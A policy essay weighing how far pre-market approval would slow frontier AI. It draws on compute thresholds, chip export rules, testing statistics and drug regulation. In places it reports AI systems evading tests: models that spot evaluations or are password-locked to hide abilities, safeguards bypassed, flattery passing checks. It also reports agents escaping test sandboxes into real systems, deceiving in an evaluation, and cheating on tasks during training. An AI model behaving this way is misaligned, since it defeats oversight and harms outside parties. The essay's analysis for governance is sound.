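Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, such as better model designs and cleaner training data. If the computation needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor *g* each year, a model that needs *C* operations today will need *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. If *g* is 3, a run of 10²⁶ operations shrinks to 10²⁶/27, or about 4 × 10²⁴, in three years. It would cost between $4 million and $9 million even if chips got no cheaper. Far more companies would have enough chips to finish it in 90 days, because they would need about 1,400 instead of 37,000.

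Researchers disagree about how fast the computation needed is falling. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The low end is close to a 2024 estimate that the computation needed halves every eight months, and to the result in *The Price of Progress* (2025), which compared the prices of open-weight models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Yearly fall | Source of the estimate | A 10²⁶ run after three years | Time until it needs less than 10²⁵ |
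|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10²² | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The two highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI, a research institute that advocates halting frontier AI development, took a series of scores on a general test of ability and tracked over time the smallest training run that had reached each one. The average depends on weights the author chose by judgment, and the gap between 16 and 60 suggests the choice matters a lot. The method probably also counts savings from imitating stronger models, which are not improvements in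 training methods. Threefold is therefore a cautious assumption for a regulator, which would still want to include those savings because its threshold fails whenever someone reaches the ability with a smaller training run, whatever the method.

Evidence also suggests that small runs benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more computation in larger runs: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that pattern holds, dividing by three every year overstates how far a small developer can get. A government that limited the growth of training runs would then also slow the rate at which its own threshold becomes outdated.

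How much erosion matters depends on what the government wants to slow. A government that wants to keep a particular ability, such as expert hacking, from becoming available has to lower its threshold every year and review more developers each time. One that wants to slow the frontier can let the threshold rise with the largest runs, which have grown about fivefold a year. It would then have few applicants and could ignore companies repeating the achievements of three years earlier.

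### Computation after training

Even a compute threshold that keeps up with training methods can miss the most capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. A threshold between the two would have required approval for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5.

Part of the reason is that developers now put more computation into later stages. They train a finished model further by rewarding correct answers, and they let it work through a problem at length before it replies. A customer can also pay for a hundred attempts and keep the best. The computation used to answer questions does not appear in the training total, and it keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of test performance fell between fivefold and tenfold a year.

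A rule can count further training toward the threshold, as California's 2025 law on frontier models does. Computation used to answer queries is harder to include because the customer often decides how much to use, months after any approval. The California law also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It doesn't require approval, but a regulator could use a similar test to decide who must apply. A test based on a company's revenue or total research spending is harder to evade than one based on the size of a single training run, but it would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply.

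### Licenses for chips

The United States already has something close to approval for one of AI's inputs. Since January 2026, it has considered applications to sell certain advanced chips to China case by case. The exporter must have the chips tested by an independent party in the United States and show that it knows its customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Like drug approval, this combines a required test with a veto. Chips are also much easier to control than models, because nobody can copy a chip over the internet and very few companies can make one.

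Chinese developers could avoid these controls by renting chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, blocks much of this renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data center will use them to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. Sites that operate as a single network count together, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading a large run over several buildings.

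The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. These would take 12 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations but only about six months to complete one of 4 × 10²⁴, so this limit will also become less effective over time. The rule also abolished an export category for model weights, which the government had created in January 2025 and then decided not to enforce. On paper, American export policy now focuses more on chips than on finished models, although the government had used export controls to stop Fable 5 only five months earlier.

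Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had made it harder to train on their models' outputs. The new rule could push the release into 2027.

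These are forecasts, made a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot may still find chips elsewhere. Chinese companies have also found ways around earlier shortages. That same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. The American chip controls introduced in 2022 did not stop Chinese developers from staying within months of the frontier.

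### Holding back inputs and holding back releases

If Moonshot's forecast is right, losing the chips would slow it much more than a pre-release review. At six-month intervals, the company would release six major models in three years. With a 30-day review of each, it would still release six, the last a month late. If the interval doubled, it would release only three. Each model might be a bigger improvement after a year's work, but probably not by enough to make up the difference.

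The same comparison is possible for the frontier as a whole. Researchers multiply the computation in a run by the gain in efficiency to get what they call "effective compute", as Epoch AI explains. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Suppose a government froze the size of the largest runs. Effective compute would then grow only threefold a year. Capability tends to rise by similar steps each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor, so its growth would fall to about

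ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.41

of the previous rate. A freeze would therefore cut the pace by more than half. The cut could be deeper if developers also had fewer chips for experiments, since experiments take up most of their research computing and produce many of the efficiency gains. Computation spent on answers would push the other way. Holding every finished model for 30 days changes neither factor directly.

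No government has used licenses to limit its own leading developers' access to chips. American licenses restrict Chinese companies, while OpenAI's data centers went from using 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Licensing large chip purchases or rentals at home would use the same tools, but it would also affect the half of OpenAI's computing that serves existing users, unless officials could separate that from research. Developers would keep the chips they already had, so the limits would take effect gradually, as companies failed to get the additional chips they had planned on.

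### When thousands of firms adapt one model

Chips and data centers identify the firm that trains a frontier model, but they are little help in finding the firms that adapt it. A company that fine-tunes a model with 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the original run in the example above, needs about 80,000 chip-hours. That costs between $120,000 and $240,000, and 37 chips can do it in 90 days. Many adaptations need far less computing, and a firm that only writes new instructions for the model or connects it to other software doesn't train anything.

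Carpenter and Ezell see a case for requiring these firms to seek approval, but the firms usually have less money, less expertise and less information about the model than its developer. There are also too many of them to review easily. If 5,000 firms each submitted one product a year and each review took a team 30 days, the regulator would need more than 400 teams. For the dozen or so companies that train models near the frontier, about one team per company would be enough.

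The developer is therefore the more practical applicant for a general-purpose model. The regulator could require the developer to test versions that other firms could plausibly make, including one fine-tuned to remove the model's safeguards, and could let those firms rely on the approval if they met its conditions. Some products would still need their own approval, and drug regulation shows how a firm could apply without having all the developer's information. The supplier of an ingredient can give the FDA a confidential file, and a drug company can refer to that file in its application without reading it. An AI developer could do the same for a hospital software firm.

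Making the developer apply would also concentrate the delay in one review. If the regulator held back a model, every product that depended on it would be delayed too. After approval, thousands of firms could start adapting the model at once with little further review. Making each of those firms apply would slow adoption more but do little to slow the developer.

Conditions on adaptation are easiest to enforce for a hosted model, because the developer can inspect and refuse each fine-tuning job, which nobody can do for an open-weight model. In medicine, doctors decide how to use an approved drug, and they can lose their licenses or be sued if they use it recklessly. Most firms that adapt AI models can also be sued, but no professional body can stop them from operating.

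## Physical trials and software evaluations

Testing causes most of the delay in approving a drug. New drugs spend about nine years in three phases of human trials, whereas OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the US government for only about a month before its planned release. Drug trials take longer partly because they involve waits that nobody can shorten.

### Waiting for patients and harvests

Money can shorten a drug trial only so far. Eisai and Biogen tested whether their drug lecanemab slowed the decline of patients with early Alzheimer's disease. That decline takes many months to become visible, so they followed each patient for 18 months. They enrolled 1,795 people between March 2019 and March 2021. Using more hospitals might have sped up enrollment, but it could not have shortened the 18 months of follow-up, because nobody could make the disease progress faster.

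Seed companies have to wait for harvests. A company can plant its maize at more sites in Iowa, but it gets only one growing season a year there, and a drought can spoil the results. Breeders grow extra generations in warmer places during the winter, but they can't study the crop's effect on Iowa's insects there. Under rules the European Union adopted in 2013, companies also had to feed a new crop to rodents for 90 days, and using more animals doesn't shorten the study.

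If a test consists of *n* trials that each last a time *t*, and the tester can run *k* of them at once, the whole test takes about

*T* = *nt*/*k*,

and it can never take less than *t*. Spending more money raises *k*. To reduce *t*, the tester has to measure something that changes sooner.

Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on "surrogate endpoints", such as tumor growth instead of patient survival. In January 2023 the FDA gave lecanemab early, conditional approval because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency granted full approval six months later, based on an 18-month trial. A surrogate saves time only if it predicts what happens to patients, and researchers need long trials to establish that.

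### Weeks of testing for AI

In most AI evaluations, testers give a model questions or tasks and grade the results. Each trial takes seconds to hours, and a developer can run thousands of copies of the model at once. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal of the same name, points out that running evaluations is cheap compared with training. The scarcer resources are secure computers for classified tests and experts, who can earn more at AI companies. Outside testers also can't start until the developer gives them access.

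Testing periods for AI models have been short. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release that August. In 2026 President Trump's order allowed for a voluntary preview of up to 30 days. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). All the periods from 2025 and 2026 are much shorter than one patient's treatment in the lecanemab trial.

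Evaluation periods may be too short even for software. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

AI tests are also slow when they involve people. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial with 153 novices to test whether AI models would help them with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The work took about two months. People with AI models completed the core tasks no more often than people who had only the internet. Active Site published the results in February 2026, after developers had released better models. Requiring a trial like this before each release would add months of delay. Studies of longer-term effects, such as how a chatbot affects teenagers over a school year, would take even longer.

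### Thirty thousand trials

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a product causes a certain harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a harm, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials.

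Eisai and Biogen enrolled about 75 patients a month. At that pace, enrolling 30,000 would have taken 33 years, even without a placebo group. Drug companies don't attempt this. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the trial rules out only a rate above 1 in 1,000. The FDA accepts the remaining uncertainty and watches for rarer harms once the drug is on sale.

A tester could run 30,000 trials of an AI model in five hours if each answer took a minute and 100 copies ran at once. Even if each task took eight hours, 1,000 copies could finish all 30,000 in ten days.

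The answers also have to be graded. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 2,500 hours, so developers use other AI models for much of the grading. If an automated grader catches only a fraction *d* of the harms, the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). A grader that catches half the harms doubles the number of trials needed, from 30,000 to 60,000, which adds only five hours.

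### Why the cheap result proves less

The rule of three requires independent trials, but test questions often resemble each other. If a tester writes 300 questions and makes 100 small variations of each, the full set may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. The upper limit would then be about 1 in 100.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Patients in a drug trial have the disease the drug is meant to treat, although they are often younger and healthier than the patients who later take it. With a general-purpose model, nobody knows everything people will ask it next year. Carpenter and Ezell add that test questions can leak into a model's training data, so a good score may partly reflect memorization. Tests can also miss an entire kind of behavior. In April 2025, a version of GPT-4o that flattered users passed OpenAI's checks because none of them measured flattery.

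Even a perfectly representative test may be too lenient. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at that time. If each of them asked one question a week, a harm rate just under 1 in 10,000 would produce almost 50,000 harmful answers every week. To rule out a rate above 1 in a billion, a tester would need 3 billion trials. That would take three weeks if 100,000 copies of the model ran at once and each took a minute per answer. Testers can therefore check software for rare accidents at a scale that would be unworkable in medicine, but doing so would take a lot of computing power.

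Attackers are a harder problem because they don't ask typical questions. If a random attempt to get around a model's safeguards works 1 time in 10,000, someone who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and can then reuse or publish the method that worked. A regulator can learn little about this risk from the average harm rate. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, using a method that testers had not found in thousands of hours.

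Testers can look for the worst case by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. This works well for finding flaws, but finding none is weaker evidence that none exist, since the next person may try something the testers didn't think of.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that models could often tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to make this distinction, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. More trials don't help if a model misbehaves only when it detects no test, because clean results would not show how it behaves in real use.

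Developers could also exploit this deliberately. *Certified Safe* describes research on "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until a user enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software recognized laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers uncovered the fraud by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI testers can similarly make tests look more like real use, or they can examine a model's internal workings. Neither method is yet reliable enough to show whether a model would behave differently outside a test.

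### Harms that nobody can count

Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, but Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI regulators may not. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can name the possible events but can't give them probabilities. The uncertainty about AI may be worse, because it may cause harms that nobody has imagined. Red-teaming covers only the scenarios that testers think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

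Regulators of other dangerous technologies can set a numerical limit on risk. The Federal Aviation Administration permits a commercial space launch only if the expected number of casualties from certain hazards, such as falling debris, is no more than 0.0001. *Certified Safe* finds no reliable way to make a similar calculation for most AI risks.

American bills describe the risks in words instead. The text published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing "a serious risk" to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. *The Great American AI Act*, a June House draft from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), defines acceptable protection against catastrophe partly by a model's anticipated benefits. Officials would have to turn these phrases into tests, which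 could take years. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. There is no accepted measure for AI systems escaping human control or improving themselves without people.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can approve a reactor without observing its worst failure, because engineers can estimate how likely that failure is from the known failure rates of the reactor's parts. AI researchers can't estimate a model's failures this way because they can't break it into parts with known failure rates.

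### Learning to test

Carpenter and Ezell don't think these problems rule out approval permanently. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and the FDA's requirements depended on advances in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research. Regulators also learned from each other. European governments once accepted weaker experiments than the FDA did, but later moved toward the American standard.

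AI regulators might learn faster than drug regulators. *Certified Safe* suggests that testers could approximate years of FDA experience by collecting data on behavior at a large scale in a "sandbox", a protected environment that imitates real use. This seems plausible for common harms, such as bad medical advice. A popular model answers more questions in a day than any drug has patients, so researchers would soon have many errors to study.

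The comparison with drug regulation is less convincing for catastrophes, because drug regulators learned partly from disasters. Congress passed the 1938 law after a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and strengthened it in 1962 after thalidomide. Carpenter and Ezell concede that society might not easily recover from the worst AI harms, so disasters would be a terrible way to learn how to regulate AI. Drug researchers also had the advantage that human biology stayed the same over the century. AI testers have to keep up with models that change several times a year, and a test that worked on last year's model may fail on a newer one that can detect the test.

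*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's 2025 law on frontier models is an attempt to get more evidence first. It requires developers to disclose how they manage risks and gives officials ways to check those disclosures. This may eventually produce better tests, but it doesn't delay a release in the meantime.

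### What the law asks the tests to show

How long evaluations delayed a model's release would depend on what the law required. If a law only required developers to complete a fixed set of tests, testing might take days or weeks, and the added delay would be shorter because developers already run many such tests. If a law required proof that a model could not contribute to a catastrophe, no developer could supply it, and the regulator could refuse every model indefinitely.

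A workable law would probably ask for something in between. After 1962 the FDA required evidence from well-controlled trials, which was expensive, but companies knew how to produce it. *Certified Safe* mentions a standard from other risky industries that requires firms to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable and keep it below a clearly unacceptable level. Under that standard, the length of the delay would depend on how much more safety work officials thought reasonable, and a cautious official could keep asking for more.

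Whether pre-market approval slows AI would also depend on who has to produce the evidence. Under pre-market approval, the developer must satisfy the regulator, so a product stays off the market while questions remain unanswered. One option that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would instead let a government agency act when an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, or when the developer had not arranged a proper evaluation. A properly evaluated model could stay on the market even if its risks were uncertain.

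### Deadlines that allow release

Legislators can limit the delay by setting a deadline, but they must also decide what happens if the government misses it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not say how long the deadline should be, but the process could not delay a release beyond it.

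Khan objects that this rule is weakest when CAISI has the most work, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Suppose three developers submit models on the same day to an agency with one team, and each evaluation takes 30 days, the same as the deadline. The choice of rule then greatly affects the second and third models.

| If the deadline passes | First model | Second model | Third model |
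|---|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | Day 30, evaluated | Day 30, not evaluated | Day 30, not evaluated |
| The agency gets one 30-day extension | Day 30, evaluated | Day 60, evaluated | Day 60, not evaluated |
| The developer must keep waiting | Day 30, evaluated | Day 60, evaluated | Day 90, evaluated |

More staff would remove most of these differences. Khan counts only about five frontier developers in the United States, so the government could plausibly fund a team for each. A deadline after which release is allowed would then rarely matter unless an evaluation found something that needed more time.

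The 1938 American drug law allowed a drug to be sold if the FDA didn't act within 60 days, but FDA officials got around this limit by declaring applications incomplete. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify whether CAISI could similarly pause its deadline while waiting for a developer's answers. If it could, the deadline might not limit the delay very much.

*Certified Safe* notes that the 1962 law gave the FDA 180 days to review a drug, but did not make approval automatic if the agency missed the deadline. Reviews still took more than two years before user fees were introduced, so a deadline without consequences evidently did little to speed them up.

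The deadlines that came with user fees worked better because the fees also paid for staff. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of their data. If the deadlines did cause rushed reviews, an AI evaluator with a deadline might also rush, even under a law that never allowed release by default.

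Anthropic's proposal gives the developer a reason to allow enough time for independent evaluation, because it would be a violation if the evaluator lacked the time or access to do a thorough job. The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. But the evaluator would review a risk report that the developer publishes at least every six months, and the developer would not have to wait for the evaluator before every release. A poor evaluation might therefore delay the next model while the current one stayed available.

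Senator Warner's bill would impose a fixed wait of at least 21 days, with fines of at least $100,000 for each day a model was available in violation of the rules. At the minimum rate, 21 days of fines would total $2.1 million. A large training run costs more than $100 million, so a developer in a close race might pay the fines unless the government set them much higher.

Senate negotiators were also discussing whether to let the government block unsafe models, with developers able to challenge a block in court. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and had not published the bill's text. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

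## Control at the point of sale and harm before sale

If Congress lets the government block unsafe models, someone will still have to keep people from using them. Drug regulators leave most of that work to pharmacists and insurers, and a pharmacist who dispenses an unapproved drug can lose their license.

### Who could refuse an unapproved model

Grain buyers may refuse a crop even when farmers can legally grow it. In 2011 the grain company Bunge stopped accepting Syngenta's genetically modified maize at its American elevators because China had not approved it. Syngenta sued, and a federal judge declined to make Bunge take the grain. Nuclear plant operators can face similar refusals. A fuel supplier must check that the buyer's license covers the fuel before shipping it, and a plant can't sell power until a grid operator connects it.

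These businesses are dependable enforcers because they gain little from an unapproved product and could lose a license or a market by handling it. They can also easily check whether a regulator has approved it.

For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent to a pharmacy is the developer's own servers. The developer can cut off access very quickly, as Anthropic did when it shut off Fable 5 worldwide within hours of a government letter. But the developer is also the company applying for approval, as if a drug company owned every pharmacy. A regulator that doesn't trust the developer needs someone else who can refuse access to the model.

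Cloud companies could refuse to host unapproved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware. But a cloud company can't easily tell which model a customer is running, so the law would probably have to make developers declare it. Cloud companies also earn money from the models they host, though Amazon still reported the weakness in Fable 5. Google runs Gemini on its own computers, so no outside cloud company could refuse to host it.

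Payment firms can pressure a company without seeing its product. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports of illegal videos, and the site removed most of its videos within days. But most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so a payment block would reduce OpenAI's income without cutting off those users.

Corporate buyers may be the closest equivalent to hospitals and insurers. Large companies already have lawyers and security staff who decide which software employees can use. If companies were liable for damage caused by the unapproved models they used, many would refuse to use them even without inspections. None of these businesses would have much control over a model whose weights anyone can download.

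### Apple's one-day review

App stores show that a company can review software before release on a huge scale if it controls distribution. Apple controls nearly all app distribution on iPhones, although EU law has made it allow other marketplaces in the EU. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions reviewed that year, or about 25,000 a day. Apple rejected 2,093,244 (23 percent). MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports that the rejections included more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates, and that Apple uses both people and AI for the reviews.

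Apple completes 90 percent of app reviews in less than 24 hours, according to its developer page, *App Review*. Reviewers check that the app is finished, doesn't crash, and has working links and a privacy policy that explains what data it collects. They also look for copies of other apps and misleading screenshots. About 65 percent of rejected submissions broke a rule on performance, which covers crashes and missing content, while only 7 percent broke a safety rule.

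A review this short would hardly slow an AI developer. A developer that would make 20 changes a year without review, and has to see each in use before starting the next, could still make 19. In 2016, MacStories' *Apple Shortening App Review Times* relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple's average approval time had fallen from 8.8 days to 1.95 in a year. With an 8.8-day review, the same developer could make only 13 changes a year.

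Bloomberg connected the faster reviews to Apple's efforts to earn more from services, including apps. Apple takes a commission on many app sales, so it loses money when it delays a good app. A government reviewer has no such incentive and is likely to get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one.

Apple's speed also depends on how little it checks. It doesn't, for example, spend weeks testing whether an app's underlying model could help someone break into a bank. Even its simpler checks miss a lot. In 2025, Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud after they had reached the store.

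Apple has a way to handle urgent fixes, which are awkward for any approval system. A developer can ask for a faster review of a critical fix. If reviewers find other faults in a bug-fix update, they can approve the update and have the developer correct them in the next version, unless the faults raise legal or safety concerns.

Apple also enforces government decisions. It asks for proof of regulatory clearance when an app works with medical hardware, and it could also ask for proof of model approval. In 2025 it removed 2,045 apps at governments' demand, including 1,213 at Russia's. It removed each app only in the country that demanded it.

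The American law against TikTok relied on this kind of enforcement. It threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of up to $5,000 per user if they kept serving apps controlled by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The law took effect on January 19, 2025, and Apple kept 39 ByteDance apps out of its American store until February 13. TikTok went offline for less than a day. After Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to penalize the companies involved, it worked normally again for Americans who already had the app. Removing an app from a store stops new downloads and updates, but existing users can keep using it unless hosting companies also cut off service.

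App stores have even less control over hosted models. OpenAI can replace the model behind the ChatGPT app without submitting a new app to Apple, which is how the flattering version of GPT-4o reached phones. People can also use ChatGPT in a browser without installing the app.

### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, about four months after the chatbot launched. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns, and the service returned in late April.

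Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the block to study what programmers did without ChatGPT. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared four working days before the block with four working days after it and calculated

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

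Subtracting the change in the other countries removes anything that affected all four, such as the approach of Easter.

The block had no significant effect on overall output. On an average day, about 23 percent of users produced something that counted as output. The block raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about −0.9 to +2.1), so daily output is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 4 percent of its usual level. Italian programmers did close fewer "issues", though, which are reported bugs and other tasks.

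Less experienced programmers, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to produce output in the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. ChatGPT's code was often wrong in 2023, so beginners may have saved time they would have spent correcting it. The chatbot may also have distracted them. The data can't separate these explanations.

The study's first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), had a much more dramatic result. It reported that Italian programmers became about 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two business days, then recovered. That version had about 8,000 users and found the drop only among those who listed an employer or other organization. The average user released software on only about 2.4 percent of days, so the 50 percent drop was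 a fall of 1.2 percentage points. The 2024 version replaces it and is better evidence.

Some Italians looked for ways around the block. In the 2023 version's data, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, compared with an estimate based on other EU countries. VPNs can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9 percent that week. Nobody knows how many people kept using ChatGPT in these ways, because daily figures on VPN use weren't available. Many employers prohibit such tools on their networks, so a national block may be more effective at work than at home.

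The episode shows that a national regulator can quickly get a foreign company to withdraw a hosted model. It is much weaker evidence on whether approval would slow AI. The study covers four working days, too short a time for companies to change their plans, and ChatGPT was so new that few of them depended on it. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available, and OpenAI could keep developing its models and selling them almost everywhere else. A longer block on every AI tool in 2026 would probably have a larger effect, but that effect would come from losing products people already used, whereas approval usually delays a new model while the old one remains on sale.

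### Models that cause harm before release

Controls at the point of sale, such as those at pharmacies and app stores, can't prevent harm that happens inside a developer's own buildings. Developers use new models for programming and research before releasing them to the public, and some models never go on sale.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems. Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the isolated test environment and entered some of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on July 19, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

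OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, beginning in April. An outside company had supplied the test environment, which should have had no internet connection but did because of a misunderstanding. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One, an internal research model, stopped when it identified its target as real. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

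Official testing has the same problem. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August that agents took unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation.

Approval before release would not have prevented these incidents, and might have led to more of them by requiring developers to run more tests of dangerous abilities. A regulator that required such tests would also need rules for running them safely.

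The incidents slowed some development. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed training runs for its most advanced models, while Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day it found the first signs of trouble. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September another internal OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused some training. Neither company was waiting for a regulator's permission. The delays were probably short, because OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

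A longer wait before release also gives thieves more time to steal a model's weights. If the chance of theft is 1 percent each month, it is about 2 percent over two months and 11 percent over a year. Refusing approval doesn't end this risk unless the developer deletes the weights. People can also misuse a restricted model without stealing it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes outsiders who gained access to a model that Anthropic had reserved for selected users.

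### Permission to train or use a model internally

Drug and reactor regulators address harm that could occur before a sale by requiring permission much earlier. A company can start giving a new drug to volunteers if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, but a reactor developer can't start building until the NRC approves, and even TerraPower's unusually fast safety review took 18 months. A 30-day rule might not delay an AI developer, who could file a training plan while still preparing data and reserving chips. An 18-month review would last as long as it would take a company to release nine flagship models at OpenAI's early 2026 pace.

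Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring approval for training as well as for publishing weights or opening a hosted model to users. They cite drug trials and reactor permits as precedents. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, and that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

A regulator would also have little to test before training began. The FDA can look at animal results before a human trial, but an untrained model has no behavior to examine. Officials could judge the developer's security, its plans for testing, and results from smaller models. They would need to know that a run was about to start, and they couldn't determine that from chip purchases and power use alone.

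A regulator would also need to check models during training, after approving the initial plan, much as the FDA can halt a drug trial that is under way. OpenAI found that cheating on tasks and unauthorized communication between agents became more common during a later stage of training that contributed to its research model. A regulator that had approved only the initial plan would have missed this.

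A rule on internal use would give testers a finished model to examine. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, discusses a proposal that developers evaluate each model before using it to help build the next one. He thinks the proposal seems practical in principle, but doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough. The tests would have to take place in a secure environment, and somebody would have to check that it was isolated before testing began.

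Another proposal would require three to nine months of public use before a developer could use a model for its own research. At OpenAI's pace in early 2026, its researchers would be using models one to five releases old. If AI now does a large share of the research, this could slow the growth of capability far more than a 30-day hold on releases. Lorica is skeptical because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a developer's training systems. The rule would also expose the public to any dangerous model first.

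Enforcement would be difficult because no pharmacist or app store controls employees' access to their own company's models. The regulator would need access to the company's records, inspectors who understood them, and protection for employees who reported violations. Outside inspection is at least possible, since Lorica reports that Anthropic already gives researchers from METR access similar to an employee's. Officials would also have to decide what counts as research. An engineer who asks a model to fix one line of training software is using it to build its successor, but a ban on every such request would be hard to police.

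### Europe's research exemption

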